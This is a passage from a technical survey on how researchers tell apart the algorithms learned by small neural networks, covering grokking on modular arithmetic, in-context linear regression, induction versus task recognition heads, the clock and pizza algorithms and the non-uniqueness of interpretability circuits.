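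A number is usually represented as a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Such a list contains all frequencies equally, so the theory does not predict which one the network learns first. With p = 113, the squared error would start at 56/113 (0.496), and each frequency learned would lower it by 1/113. A network with only five frequencies would still have 91% of its initial squared error, although five can be enough to rank every correct answer first, as in Nanda and colleagues' network. Squared error therefore distinguishes between networks with different numbers of frequencies better than cross-entropy, which confident scores can bring close to zero whether the network uses few frequencies or many.

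This experiment is not strictly an example of grokking, because the network trains on all p² pairs and so has no unseen pairs on which it could improve later. The theory predicts the order in which the circuit forms, but not the delay between memorising and generalising. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends the analysis to longer sequences and to operations other than addition. It predicts that networks tend to learn simpler components first, and that this tendency grows stronger as the sequences get longer.

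### Modular arithmetic in context

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) combines modular arithmetic with in-context learning. Each task is a function z = ax + by modulo 29, so there are 841 tasks, one for each choice of a and b. The network is not given a or b. It receives up to 32 examples of x, y and z, and predicts each z from the examples before it.

The paper describes four phases, in which the network could handle new inputs, new tasks, both or neither, depending on how many tasks and inputs the training data contained. When a network could handle new inputs but not new tasks, He and colleagues concluded that it was recognising which of its training tasks was in use, much like the memorising predictor in regression. A six-layer transformer needed at least 256 training tasks to solve new ones. With exactly 256, it lost this ability if training continued long enough.

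For networks that could handle new tasks, they proposed two rules:

- Ratio Matching looks for an earlier example whose x and y are both multiples of the new ones by the same factor, then scales its answer. If (2, 3) gives 1, then (4, 6) gives 2.
- Modular Regression combines several examples. If (2, 3) gives 1 and (1, 0) gives 6, then (5, 6) is twice the first plus the second, so it gives 8.

The researchers tested these rules by checking which of the 841 possible inputs a network answered correctly. After one example, Ratio Matching covers only the 29 multiples of that example, and the two-layer and four-layer networks both answered only those inputs correctly. After about ten examples, the four-layer network answered nearly all inputs correctly, as Modular Regression would, but the two-layer network still followed Ratio Matching, with some errors. The four-layer network's internal activations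 supported this. With two examples, its last layer singled out inputs whose ratio y/x matched an example's, and with more examples, it grouped inputs that had the same answer.

He et al. did not calculate losses for these rules, but the losses are easy to calculate if the inputs are random and each rule guesses uniformly when it does not apply. Modular Regression then has the lowest possible loss for someone who considers all 841 tasks equally likely.

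| Rule | Average loss over 32 predictions (nats) | Loss on the last prediction (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| Ratio Matching | 2.09 | 1.18 |
| Modular Regression | 0.21 | nearly 0 |

Ratio Matching often has no answer, so the two rules would be easy to tell apart by their losses, unlike two correct algorithms for ordinary modular addition.

The paper does mention one plateau, at a loss of around 3.0, where training typically stalled when the researchers chose tasks and arranged sequences at random. This loss matches none of the three rules. A network that solved one task in nine perfectly and guessed on the rest would have about this loss, but so would many other networks. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) studies the same kind of task and also evaluates its networks by accuracy.

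### Calculated losses in recent work

In research from 2026, the calculated loss shown alongside grokking curves is usually that of a uniform guess. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trains a language model with 11,856 parameters on sums written as text, such as "7+5=" with the answer 2 for addition modulo 10. In settings that favour grokking, the loss on unseen sums stays at the uniform-guess value for a few hundred epochs, then drops sharply. The drop came between about epochs 320 and 760 in ten runs that differed only in their random seed.

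A network whose loss is at chance level may still have learned something. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes an initial plateau during which the network's features align correctly, but its outputs are too small to affect the loss much. Once the outputs grow, the loss drops rapidly towards zero. In a more extreme case, with specially constructed starting weights, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan proved that the training loss stays within about 0.02 nats of ln p throughout, while accuracy on unseen pairs rises from zero to 100%. The network ends up giving the correct answer only slightly more probability than the others.

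Mainali and Teixeira also compared a grokking transformer's training loss with the curve they calculated for linear regression. Both curves had plateaus and sudden drops, but the similarity was only qualitative, and their formula was for a different task.

Most claims about which algorithm a grokking network uses, and when that algorithm forms, rest on the network's weights or activations rather than its loss. For example, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studies networks trained with so many wrong labels that they never generalise. It extracts the phases of the main waves in their weights and uses them to build idealised networks. These reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the trained networks. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. Some of the accuracy comes from the reconstruction, which replaces the trained weights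 with clean waves, but the phases came from the trained networks.

Evidence from the weights can also seem to conflict. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), weight decay removes unneeded frequencies from two-layer networks during grokking. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found that weight decay adds frequencies in transformers trained with p = 53. When training continued long after grokking, the number of frequencies in use approached the maximum of 26, but it stayed low when Schiffman switched weight decay off.

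His explanation is that spreading the work over many frequencies takes smaller weights overall. If m equally useful frequencies must together supply a lead of δ, each supplies δ/m, and the sum of their squares is δ²/m, which falls as m grows. The two findings may be compatible, because weight decay could remove stray frequencies from each hidden unit while the network as a whole starts using more of them. Measuring the loss does little to settle whether they are, since it is already close to zero when the extra frequencies appear.

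## When do algorithms with the same training loss differ on new inputs?

Training loss is measured only on inputs that the training program generates. If two candidate algorithms make nearly the same predictions on those inputs, comparing training losses cannot show which of them a network resembles. A researcher who controls the data can also generate other inputs on which the candidates' predictions differ widely.

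### Stored tasks and fresh tasks

In regression, the memorising predictor and ridge regression have almost the same training loss when the number of training vectors, M, is large. Ridge regression is a weighted average of regression vectors over the whole normal distribution, and the memorising predictor is the same average over the M training vectors, which are drawn at random from that distribution. The memorising predictor therefore converges to ridge regression for any fixed context as M grows, as Carroll and colleagues note.

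The list must be longer when the context is more informative. Before the first example, ridge regression predicts zero and the memorising predictor uses the average of the M listed vectors, so their normalised losses differ by only 1/M on average. Each example makes some vectors implausible, and after b bits of information roughly M/2^b still fit. In the main setting of Raventós and colleagues, eight examples supply 14 bits, which narrow a list of 2¹⁴ vectors to about one but leave about 64 from a list of 2²⁰. The average of those 64 is still fairly close to the ridge estimate.

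In a very long context, ridge regression finds the correct vector whether or not it is on the list. The memorising predictor finds it only if it is listed, and otherwise converges to the nearest listed vector. With M listed vectors and d variables, the squared distance from the correct vector to the nearest listed one falls roughly in proportion to M^(−2/d), so with 8 variables it takes 16 times as many vectors to halve the squared distance.

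Suppose the list contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the noise variance is 0.25. The context gives the answers for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the noise in both happens to be zero. The network must predict the answer for (1, 2). If the task is the stored vector (1, 0), the answers in the context are 1 and 0. If it is a new vector, (1, 0.6), they are 1 and 0.6. For the new vector, the squared errors of the stored vectors are 0.36, 1.16 and 6.56, so their weights are 83%, 17% and almost zero. The memorising estimate is therefore (0.83, 0.17), while the ridge estimate is (0.80, 0.48). The table also shows the predictions when each example appears ten times.

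| Task | Correct answer | Memorising, 2 examples | Ridge, 2 examples | Memorising, 20 examples | Ridge, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored vector (1, 0) | 1 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| New vector (1, 0.6) | 2.2 | 1.17 | 1.76 | 1.00 | 2.15 |

With more examples, the two predictions get closer on the stored task but further apart on the new one, where the memorising predictor comes to assign almost all its probability to the wrong vector.

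Researchers can therefore test the network on newly drawn tasks throughout training and plot a second loss curve, with its own reference line for each predictor. Carroll and colleagues saw the loss on this second curve fall towards ridge regression's and then rise again. A match is strong evidence only for the predictor that is optimal for that curve's tasks, so the second curve is the better test for ridge regression and the training curve for the memorising predictor.

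Even together, the two curves cover only inputs like those in training. Carroll and colleagues caution that their networks may not behave like either predictor on every possible sequence.

### Gradient descent and Newton's method

With noise-free data and enough examples, several regression methods approach the same answer. They differ in how well they recover w along directions where the inputs vary little.

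Let S be the matrix XᵀX, scaled so that its largest eigenvalue is 1. An eigenvalue λ measures how much the example inputs vary in one direction. Each method leaves some fraction of w unrecovered in that direction:

- Least squares leaves nothing.
- Ridge regression with penalty μ leaves μ/(λ + μ).
- Gradient descent multiplies the unrecovered fraction by 1 − λ at every step, if the step size is 1 and it starts from zero. After k steps it leaves (1 − λ)^k.
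- Newton's method, in the iterative form used here, improves an estimate M of the inverse of S by replacing it with 2M − MSM. If the unrecovered fraction is r = 1 − mλ, where m is the eigenvalue of M in that direction, the next one is 1 − 2mλ + m²λ² = r². Starting from M = S, the method leaves (1 − λ²)^(2^k) after k iterations.

| Method | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | 0 | 0 |
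| Ridge regression, μ = 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.50 |
| Gradient descent, 10 steps | 0 | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| Newton's method, 5 iterations | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.997 |
| Newton's method, 16 iterations | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. All the methods in the table are nearly indistinguishable when it is 2, but they can be told apart when it is 100. To bring the unrecovered fraction below 1% in every direction, gradient descent needs 7 steps at a condition number of 2 and 459 at 100, while Newton's method needs 5 and 16 iterations. Newton's method starts slowly in a direction with a small eigenvalue, but it soon overtakes gradient descent because each iteration squares the unrecovered fraction.

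These differences may have little effect on an ordinary loss even when the data is ill-conditioned, because a new input rarely varies much in the neglected directions. Suppose ten of 20 directions have variance 100 and the other ten have variance 1. In a long context, ten gradient steps recover w completely in the first group of directions but recover only 10% of it in the second. The normalised error is only 0.8%, because the second group accounts for about 1% of the variance in the answers. It rises to 82% if the new input varies only in the second group's directions.

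Finite prompts are also worse conditioned than the distribution they come from. With 20 independent standard normal input variables, the large-dimension formula gives a condition number for XᵀX of about 34 for 40 examples and 2.5 for 400. The condition number is largest when there are about as many examples as variables.

### What the layers of a trained network compute

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, used this difference in speed to compare a transformer with gradient descent and Newton's method. They trained a 12-layer network on noise-free functions of 20 variables with up to 40 examples, as Garg and colleagues had done. They then froze the network and trained a new output layer on the activations of each layer in turn, to measure how good a prediction could be made at that depth.

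The predictions improved from layer to layer. For each layer, the researchers found the numbers of Newton iterations and gradient steps whose errors were most similar to the network's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer advanced by about three Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The formulas above suggest this growth, since three Newton iterations raise the unrecovered fraction to the eighth power, and gradient descent would need about eight times as many steps to match that.

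A repeat of the experiment used data with ten variances of 100 and ten of 1, with the directions chosen at random for every sequence so that no fixed correction could help. The network's performance closely matched 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on ordinary data, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge. This is strong evidence that the network doesn't take one plain gradient step per layer, or even a few.

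The evidence for Newton's method in particular is weaker. BFGS, another method that uses curvature information, also advanced in step with the layers, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also proved that a transformer can perform k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers. That construction would manage only 4 iterations with 12 layers and would need 29 layers for 21 iterations, so the trained network must be doing something more compact. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives another construction, which needs two layers of linear attention for one Newton step of matrix inversion.

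The main reply came from Vladymyrov and colleagues in 2024. According to Fu and colleagues, a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method by approximating the inverse implicitly, and it then converges just as fast. Fu and colleagues count this as support for their claim, since the variant is effectively second-order. However, the result means that convergence speed rules out plain gradient descent but not some similar methods, such as the GD++ rule that von Oswald and colleagues fitted to their deeper networks.

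In a later test of precision, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (*Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*) found that the mean squared error of transformers levelled off at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude above that of gradient descent, even when the examples fully determined the answer. One more Newton iteration should reduce an error of 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻¹⁰. Fu and colleagues had also seen progress slow in the last layers, and suggested that training does little to make a network more exact once the error is very small. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) separates two possible causes: the architecture cannot express a precise algorithm, or training fails to find one.

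Fu and colleagues also give an example of two methods that have similar losses but differ on other inputs. An LSTM trained on the same task had about the same error as five Newton iterations. They then tested both methods on inputs that had already appeared in the context. The LSTM was more accurate on recent examples than on early ones, while five Newton iterations were equally accurate on both. In this respect the LSTM resembled online gradient descent, which updates its estimate after each example and gradually becomes less accurate on earlier ones.

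### Inputs from outside the training distribution

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested whether a network that resembles least squares on its training inputs still does so in directions absent from its training data. They trained a 12-layer transformer on inputs with 20 variables, all drawn from a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace. They then tested it on that subspace, on the 10-dimensional subspace at right angles to it, and on the full space, with up to 40 noise-free examples each time.

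Least squares solves all three tests exactly, given enough examples. The transformer did well on inputs from the training subspace, but its error was far higher on inputs from the orthogonal subspace. On inputs that mixed the two, its error rose gradually as the orthogonal part grew.

These training inputs cannot distinguish least squares from a rule that first discards everything outside the training subspace and then applies least squares. The two rules make identical predictions throughout training. On new inputs, their losses are easy to calculate. With 40 examples from the full space, least squares has zero error. The projecting rule treats the discarded part of each answer as noise, and its normalised error is

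½ · (1 + 10/(40 − 10 − 1)) = 0.67

The projecting rule always predicts zero on the orthogonal subspace, so its normalised error there is 1. Hill and colleagues included this rule in their comparison, and the transformer's errors did not match the rule's errors either.

Activations just before the output layer also changed. For prompts from the training subspace, they varied mostly along the same two directions. The researchers defined a region meant to contain the activations for 95% of such prompts, and it did so for 94% of new prompts from the training subspace but only 19% of those from the orthogonal one. For a network trained on the full space, the figures were 91% and 93%. The unfamiliar inputs therefore put the network trained on the subspace into an unusual internal state, although this does not show which computation went wrong.

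In another version, the inputs covered the full space but the regression vectors came from a 10-dimensional subspace. The results were similar, but they are weaker evidence of a failure to learn because least squares is not the optimal rule for that training task. The optimal rule uses the subspace, which leaves only ten unknowns, so it has zero error after ten examples, when least squares still has a normalised error of 0.5. In related experiments with subspaces of 5, 10 and 15 dimensions, the networks' errors levelled off after about as many examples as the subspace had dimensions, as the optimal rule's would. A network that has learned this rule should fail on regression vectors outside the subspace.

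The experiments contradict the claim that these transformers perform least squares on all inputs. Even within the training distribution, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares once there were more examples than unknowns. That ratio overstates the difference, because least squares has only rounding error on noise-free data.

In earlier, more favourable results, Garg and colleagues found that in-context regression still worked after some changes to the prompts, including differences between the examples and the new input. Hill and colleagues attribute this success to the changes being within the prompt. Another difference is that Garg and colleagues' network had trained on inputs in all 20 directions.

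Wider training data can help considerably. Hill and colleagues multiplied the inputs by factors from 0.5 to 10 and found that a network trained at a single scale soon made large errors, while one trained at scales 1, 2 and 3 stayed much more accurate. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar effect with functions built from cosine waves. A transformer trained on multiples of one wave failed on sums of three waves. Another, trained on multiples of each of the three waves separately, had negligible error on their sums, although no sum had appeared in training.

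### Could the approximation hold only within the training range?

One could reply to Hill and colleagues that a network may approximate least squares closely on its training inputs but be unable to do so elsewhere, because training does not select for any particular behavior on inputs that never occur. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) distinguishes in-distribution in-context learning, where a network is accurate on prompts like those in training, from distribution-independent in-context learning, where it is accurate whenever the examples determine the answer. Least squares has both for linear functions.

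Their transformers trained on noise-free polynomials whose inputs and coefficients lay between −1 and 1. At test time, they let the coefficients range from −σ to σ. For straight lines, always predicting zero has a mean squared error of 4σ²/9, which puts the measured errors in proportion:

| Coefficient range σ | Mean squared error | Share of the error from predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.002% |
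| 2 | 0.04 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.62 | 16% |
| 5 | 4.29 | 39% |
| 10 | 27.06 | 61% |

Part of the reason is that standard transformers rescale their final activations to a limited size before the output layer. Naim and colleagues proved that this puts a fixed bound on the predictions, so such a network cannot perform least squares for arbitrarily large answers, whatever it has learned. The bound doesn't explain all of the error, though, because a network trained without the final rescaling still had an error of 35.98 at σ = 10, compared with 0.0000044 at σ = 1.

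The researchers also multiplied all the answers in a prompt by a constant. The predictions of least squares, ridge regression with a fixed penalty, gradient descent from zero and Newton's method all scale by the same constant. The transformers' predictions grew more slowly, so they matched none of these methods outside the training range.

One of their results is hard to reconcile with this. They report that the overall pattern of failure remained when they divided each prompt's answers by their typical size and then scaled the prediction back up. Multiplying a polynomial's coefficients by σ only multiplies its answers by σ, so exact normalisation would make prompts with σ = 10 look just like ordinary ones, and the error as a share of the zero-prediction error could not increase. Any remaining failure would have to come from inexact normalisation or from changes in the inputs.

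Failure outside the training range also does not mean that a network has no definite algorithm. Zhang and colleagues proved exactly which rule their linear attention layer learns, and it fails when the distribution of inputs changes. If the layer trained on inputs with variance 1 and long prompts, it estimates w as the average of yᵢxᵢ. Doubling every input multiplies this estimate by four, so the predictions are four times the correct answers. Other rules that work well on the original data respond differently:

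| Rule, in a long noise-free context | Answers doubled | Inputs doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | correct | correct |
| One gradient step of size 1 | correct | four times the correct answer |
| Ten gradient steps of size 1 | correct | wrong by a factor of about 59,000 |
| Newton's method, rescaled to the data | correct | correct |
| Memorising predictor, stored task | uses the stored vector nearest to 2w | correct |

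The way a model fails on new inputs can therefore identify its algorithm when training inputs could not. The linear layer still works when only the new input changes scale, which Zhang and colleagues' proof also predicts. In their experiments, larger transformers with nonlinear layers performed better on changed inputs, especially after training on a variety of input distributions.

Some transformers do use an exact formula. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a linear-attention transformer that computes the least-squares estimate for simple linear regression, and gives an example in which training produces this implementation. The training target was the least-squares estimate itself, and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights encouraged a sparse solution. This shows that training can find such a formula, but these conditions favour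 it more than ordinary training does.

### Choosing inputs that separate the candidates

Inputs are most useful when the candidates' predictions differ from each other by much more than the network's prediction differs from the closest of them. A researcher can calculate where the candidates disagree most before running the network. If two linear rules estimate the weights as ŵ₁ and ŵ₂ from the same examples, their predictions for a new input x differ by (ŵ₁ − ŵ₂) · x. Among inputs of a given length, the difference is largest when x points along ŵ₁ − ŵ₂. In the earlier case with two examples from a new task, the memorising and ridge estimates were (0.83, 0.17) and (0.80, 0.48). Their predictions are 0.83 and 0.80 for the input (1, 0), but 0.17 and 0.48 for (0, 1).

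The best place to look first for prompts that separate two candidate algorithms is the training distribution. The researcher can generate many ordinary prompts, calculate both candidates' predictions and keep the prompts where they disagree most. For gradient descent and Newton's method, these will tend to be prompts with about as many examples as variables. If a network follows neither candidate on these prompts, the mismatch can't be explained by a lack of training on such inputs, although very rare prompts have little influence on training. Halving the answers in a prompt is another test that usually stays within the range of the training data.

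If the candidates agree too closely on all ordinary prompts, the following precautions make tests outside the training distribution easier to interpret:

- Change one property at a time, in small steps, and calculate every candidate's expected error at each step. An abrupt failure at the edge of the training range suggests that the approximation has broken down, while an error that follows one candidate's calculated curve supports that candidate.
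- Include changed inputs on which all the candidates still agree. To test ill-conditioned inputs, for instance, add well-conditioned ones of the same overall size. If the network fails on those too, the test cannot distinguish the candidates.
- Train a second network on the wider distribution, as Hill and colleagues did, to check that the architecture can handle the new inputs at all.
- Measure the distance from the network's predictions to each candidate's, as well as the loss.
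- Keep one kind of changed input for a final test. A researcher who adjusts a candidate after seeing where it fails needs inputs that played no part in the adjustment.

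## Can different mechanisms make the same predictions?

If two networks give the same probabilities for every possible input, no test inputs can show whether they compute those probabilities in the same way, so researchers have to look inside the networks. For example, two quite different circuits can reach the bigram rule's loss when predicting Markov chains in context.

### Two circuits for the bigram rule

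Suppose the context is ABAABBA. The current symbol is A, and the earlier A's were followed by B, A and B, so the raw bigram estimate is two-thirds B and one-third A.

An induction head gets this estimate by searching the context for earlier A's and averaging the symbols that followed them.

Gibson and colleagues found another circuit in transformers that had memorised their training chains, and called it a task recognition head. It does not search for anything. It works in three steps:

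1. The first attention layer and feedforward block encode each pair of neighbouring symbols as a vector, λ(previous symbol, symbol).
2. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole context, which gives a single vector φ.
3. The second feedforward block combines φ with the current symbol and outputs the probabilities of the next one.

The encoding has to be nonlinear. A linear encoding would be the sum of one vector for the symbol and another for its predecessor, and averaging it would leave only the symbol frequencies. The sequences AABBAABB... and ABABABAB... would have the same φ in a long context, although A is followed by A half the time in the first sequence and never in the second.

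In a memorising network, φ identifies the chain, and the last step retrieves that chain's stored probabilities. The same circuit can also compute the bigram rule. Suppose λ has one entry for every possible pair, with a 1 for the pair that occurred and 0 for the rest. φ is then a table of pair frequencies, which for ABAABBA are 2/6 for AB, 2/6 for BA, 1/6 for AA and 1/6 for BB. The last step takes the entries that start with the current symbol A (AB and AA) and rescales them to add up to 1. The result is again two-thirds B and one-third A.

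Gibson and colleagues found that this requires φ to have about as many dimensions as there are transition probabilities (100 for ten symbols) and the training list to contain enough chains. If the list is short, the network learns to recognise the chains on it, even when φ is large enough to hold the whole table of transition probabilities.

They showed this in a minimal model that receives the symbol pairs directly, averages their encodings and decodes the result, so it cannot form an induction head. When φ was large enough, its loss on both listed and new chains approached the bigram rule's as the list grew. Memorising depended much more on the decoder than on the encoder. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers cut the number of chains at which memorising still helped by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the encoder made almost no difference. They also trained a full transformer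 whose second layer had to attend evenly, which again rules out an induction head. It still learned to predict like the bigram rule once its internal vectors had about 100 dimensions.

A plateau at the bigram rule's loss is therefore compatible with either circuit, though ordinary training may not produce both. The standard transformer in these experiments had 64-dimensional vectors, too small for the full table, and it formed an induction head when it generalised. For a wider network, the loss alone would not be enough to tell which circuit had formed.

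### Telling the two circuits apart

The quickest test is to measure where the second layer attends. With ten symbols, a layer that attends evenly puts about a tenth of its attention on symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one, while an ideal induction head puts all of its attention there. Gibson and colleagues counted a network as having an induction head if this share rose above 0.45 during training.

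They also calculated the effective number of positions attended to, e^H, where H is the entropy of the attention weights. In a context of 256 symbols, this number would be about 26 for an ideal induction head and 256 for an ideal task recognition head. Attention in the first layer does not distinguish the circuits, because both use it to find the previous symbol.

Attention patterns show which positions a layer reads, but not how later layers use the information. To find out, Gibson and colleagues removed connections from the network. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total that all later blocks read, so they could draw the network as a graph with 23 connections. They removed one connection at a time by replacing the vector passing along it with its average over 512 sequences, then measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. They kept the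 connections whose removal changed the predictions most, then removed all the others at once to check that the remaining circuit still worked.

The task recognition head needed the connection that carries the current symbol from the first feedforward block to the second. The induction head did not, because it had already used the current symbol in its search. That search ran mainly through the first feedforward block, whereas the textbook induction head's search goes directly from one attention layer to the next. Gibson and colleagues consider the two versions functionally equivalent, so even the term "induction head" covers more than one mechanism.

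Some of the traced circuits were incomplete. In networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, the task recognition circuit performed poorly until the researchers restored many more connections.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded φ, the second attention layer's output, on a sequence from one chain, then inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network combined the first chain's transition probabilities with the second sequence's current symbol. φ therefore carried the information about the chain, and the current symbol reached the output by a separate route.

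An induction head should respond differently to this swap, because its second layer's output is already a prediction of what follows one particular symbol. Suppose the recorded sequence ends in A and comes from a chain that switches from A to B with probability 0.1 and from B to A with probability 0.5. The sequence that receives the vector ends in B. A task recognition head would give A a probability of 0.5, which is the chain's probability of A after B, while an induction head would give it 0.9, the probability of A after A. Gibson and colleagues report the swap only for memorising networks, so this difference is still a prediction.

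The swap also cannot show whether a task recognition head is memorising or generalising, since a table of pair frequencies would transfer just as well as a chain's identity. The researchers therefore trained linear decoders to recover either the chain or the pair frequencies from φ, and compared the results with those for vectors optimised for each purpose. When the training list was short enough, φ held more information about the chain than a vector optimised for pair frequencies did, but it never held more about the pair frequencies than a vector optimised for identifying the chain.

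### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition also has more than one solution. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention used the trigonometric algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described. A network that had to attend evenly to both inputs learned a different algorithm. Zhong and colleagues call the first algorithm the clock and the second the pizza.

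Like the clock, the pizza places a and b on a circle, at angles w·a and w·b, where w = 2πk/59 for some frequency k. But instead of multiplying sines and cosines to add the angles, it averages the two points. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

For a given a + b, the midpoint always lies on the same line through the centre, but it can be on either side of the centre depending on a − b. The network removes this ambiguity by taking absolute values. Since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, this step also turns the half-angle w(a + b)/2 into the full angle. The scores for a possible answer c are then

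- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest for the right answer, so either algorithm can reach perfect accuracy and a loss near zero. But the pizza's predictions are less confident when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. With k = 1, the extra factor is 1 when a = b but only 0.027 when the numbers are 29 apart. Using several circles compensates for this, since a pair that is opposite on one circle can be closer together on another. The pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% when only one circle was kept. With three circles it was 91.4%, while the clock network's accuracy was 100%.

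They used two measures to classify networks automatically:

- **Distance irrelevance** is how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b, divided by how much it varies among all pairs. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.
- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how a score responds to small changes in the internal vectors for a and b. An average treats the two alike, but a product generally does not. The pizza network had a similarity of 99.4% and the clock network 33.4%.

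Researchers can calculate distance irrelevance from the network's output scores alone, so if they know what to look for, they can detect part of the difference between these mechanisms without examining the network's internals.

The formula also needs to be chosen carefully. On single circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. The clock formula would account for about 80% even in a network that implemented the pizza algorithm perfectly, so the 75% is not evidence that this network uses the clock algorithm.

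Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually from even to ordinary. Networks switched from pizza to clock fairly abruptly, and wider networks switched closer to ordinary attention. But many networks learned other solutions. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles closely enough to pass the researchers' test. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the paper doesn't explain.

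Later papers question whether the clock and the pizza are really different. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues released and found their intermediate representations nearly identical. Both formed a disc and depended on the distance between a and b.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. In one pizza network, for example, a group of hidden units with frequency 15 responded to roughly every fourth number. Other groups responded at other spacings, and all the groups together singled out the answer. This shared description is compatible with the measured difference in gradients because it is abstract enough to cover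 networks that carry out different operations.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fixing the level of description leaves only one correct explanation, using networks small enough for an exhaustive search. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

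They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These had an average of 536 interpretations each, where an interpretation is a way of assigning logic gates to a subnetwork's units that is consistent with their activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's intermediate steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

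Larger networks had many more explanations. Increasing each hidden layer from two units to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates.

One objection is that the subnetwork test is too lenient, since a subnetwork passes if it gets the right answers on its own, even if the full network doesn't rely on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) has a simple example. Two units, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A, only B, or both reproduces the output. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B.

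Intervening on single units distinguishes the circuits. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units passes every test. Some of the 85 subnetworks may have counted as circuits only because the test was weak. Stricter tests may still leave more than one candidate, however, because the 159 matches had already passed a test based on interventions.

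The same doubt applies to Gibson and colleagues' circuits. A graph with 23 connections has about 8.4 million subsets of connections, and they tested only circuits close to the ones they had traced. The attention measures and the swapping experiment strengthen their case because they provide evidence separate from the tracing.

Findings on language models are mixed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. So many subsets of connections are possible that some add up to nearly the same output, and a small difference in output does not change the answer if the model scores that answer well above the alternatives. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits with identical functions in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, found that the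 alternative circuits it studied were not interchangeable.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The proof's reasoning would lead us to expect the opposite, since a clear preference leaves more room for small differences.

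Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any explanation that makes this possible may be good enough, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. But someone who wants to know which algorithm a network has learned needs more than successful prediction or control.

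### What equivalent networks share

Another response is to look for what all equivalent networks have in common. Schiffman looks for directions in which a network's hidden activations vary strongly and to which its output is sensitive. He calls a small set of these directions an algorithmic core if keeping only them preserves performance and removing them reduces performance to about chance.

Three one-layer transformers trained on the same four-state Markov chain had almost unrelated weights, but each had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activations. The cores also pointed in unrelated directions, with an overlap of 0.02–0.04 on the usual measure, compared with about 0.05 for two random three-dimensional subspaces. Yet after a linear change of coordinates, the activations in different cores had a correlation of about 0.99.

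Schiffman also fitted a linear rule that predicts each state of the core from the previous one. The rule's eigenvalues, which describe how it stretches, shrinks or rotates the core, closely matched those of the chain's transition matrix. He concludes that the networks represent the chain's dynamics internally.

Much of this agreement could come from the task instead of the algorithm. The best prediction depends only on the current symbol, and four distinct points generally span three dimensions once their average is subtracted. If the core only encodes the current symbol, its successive states follow the chain automatically, and the fitted rule would have the chain's eigenvalues however the network used that code. The removal experiments are better evidence because they show that the network's performance depends on the core.

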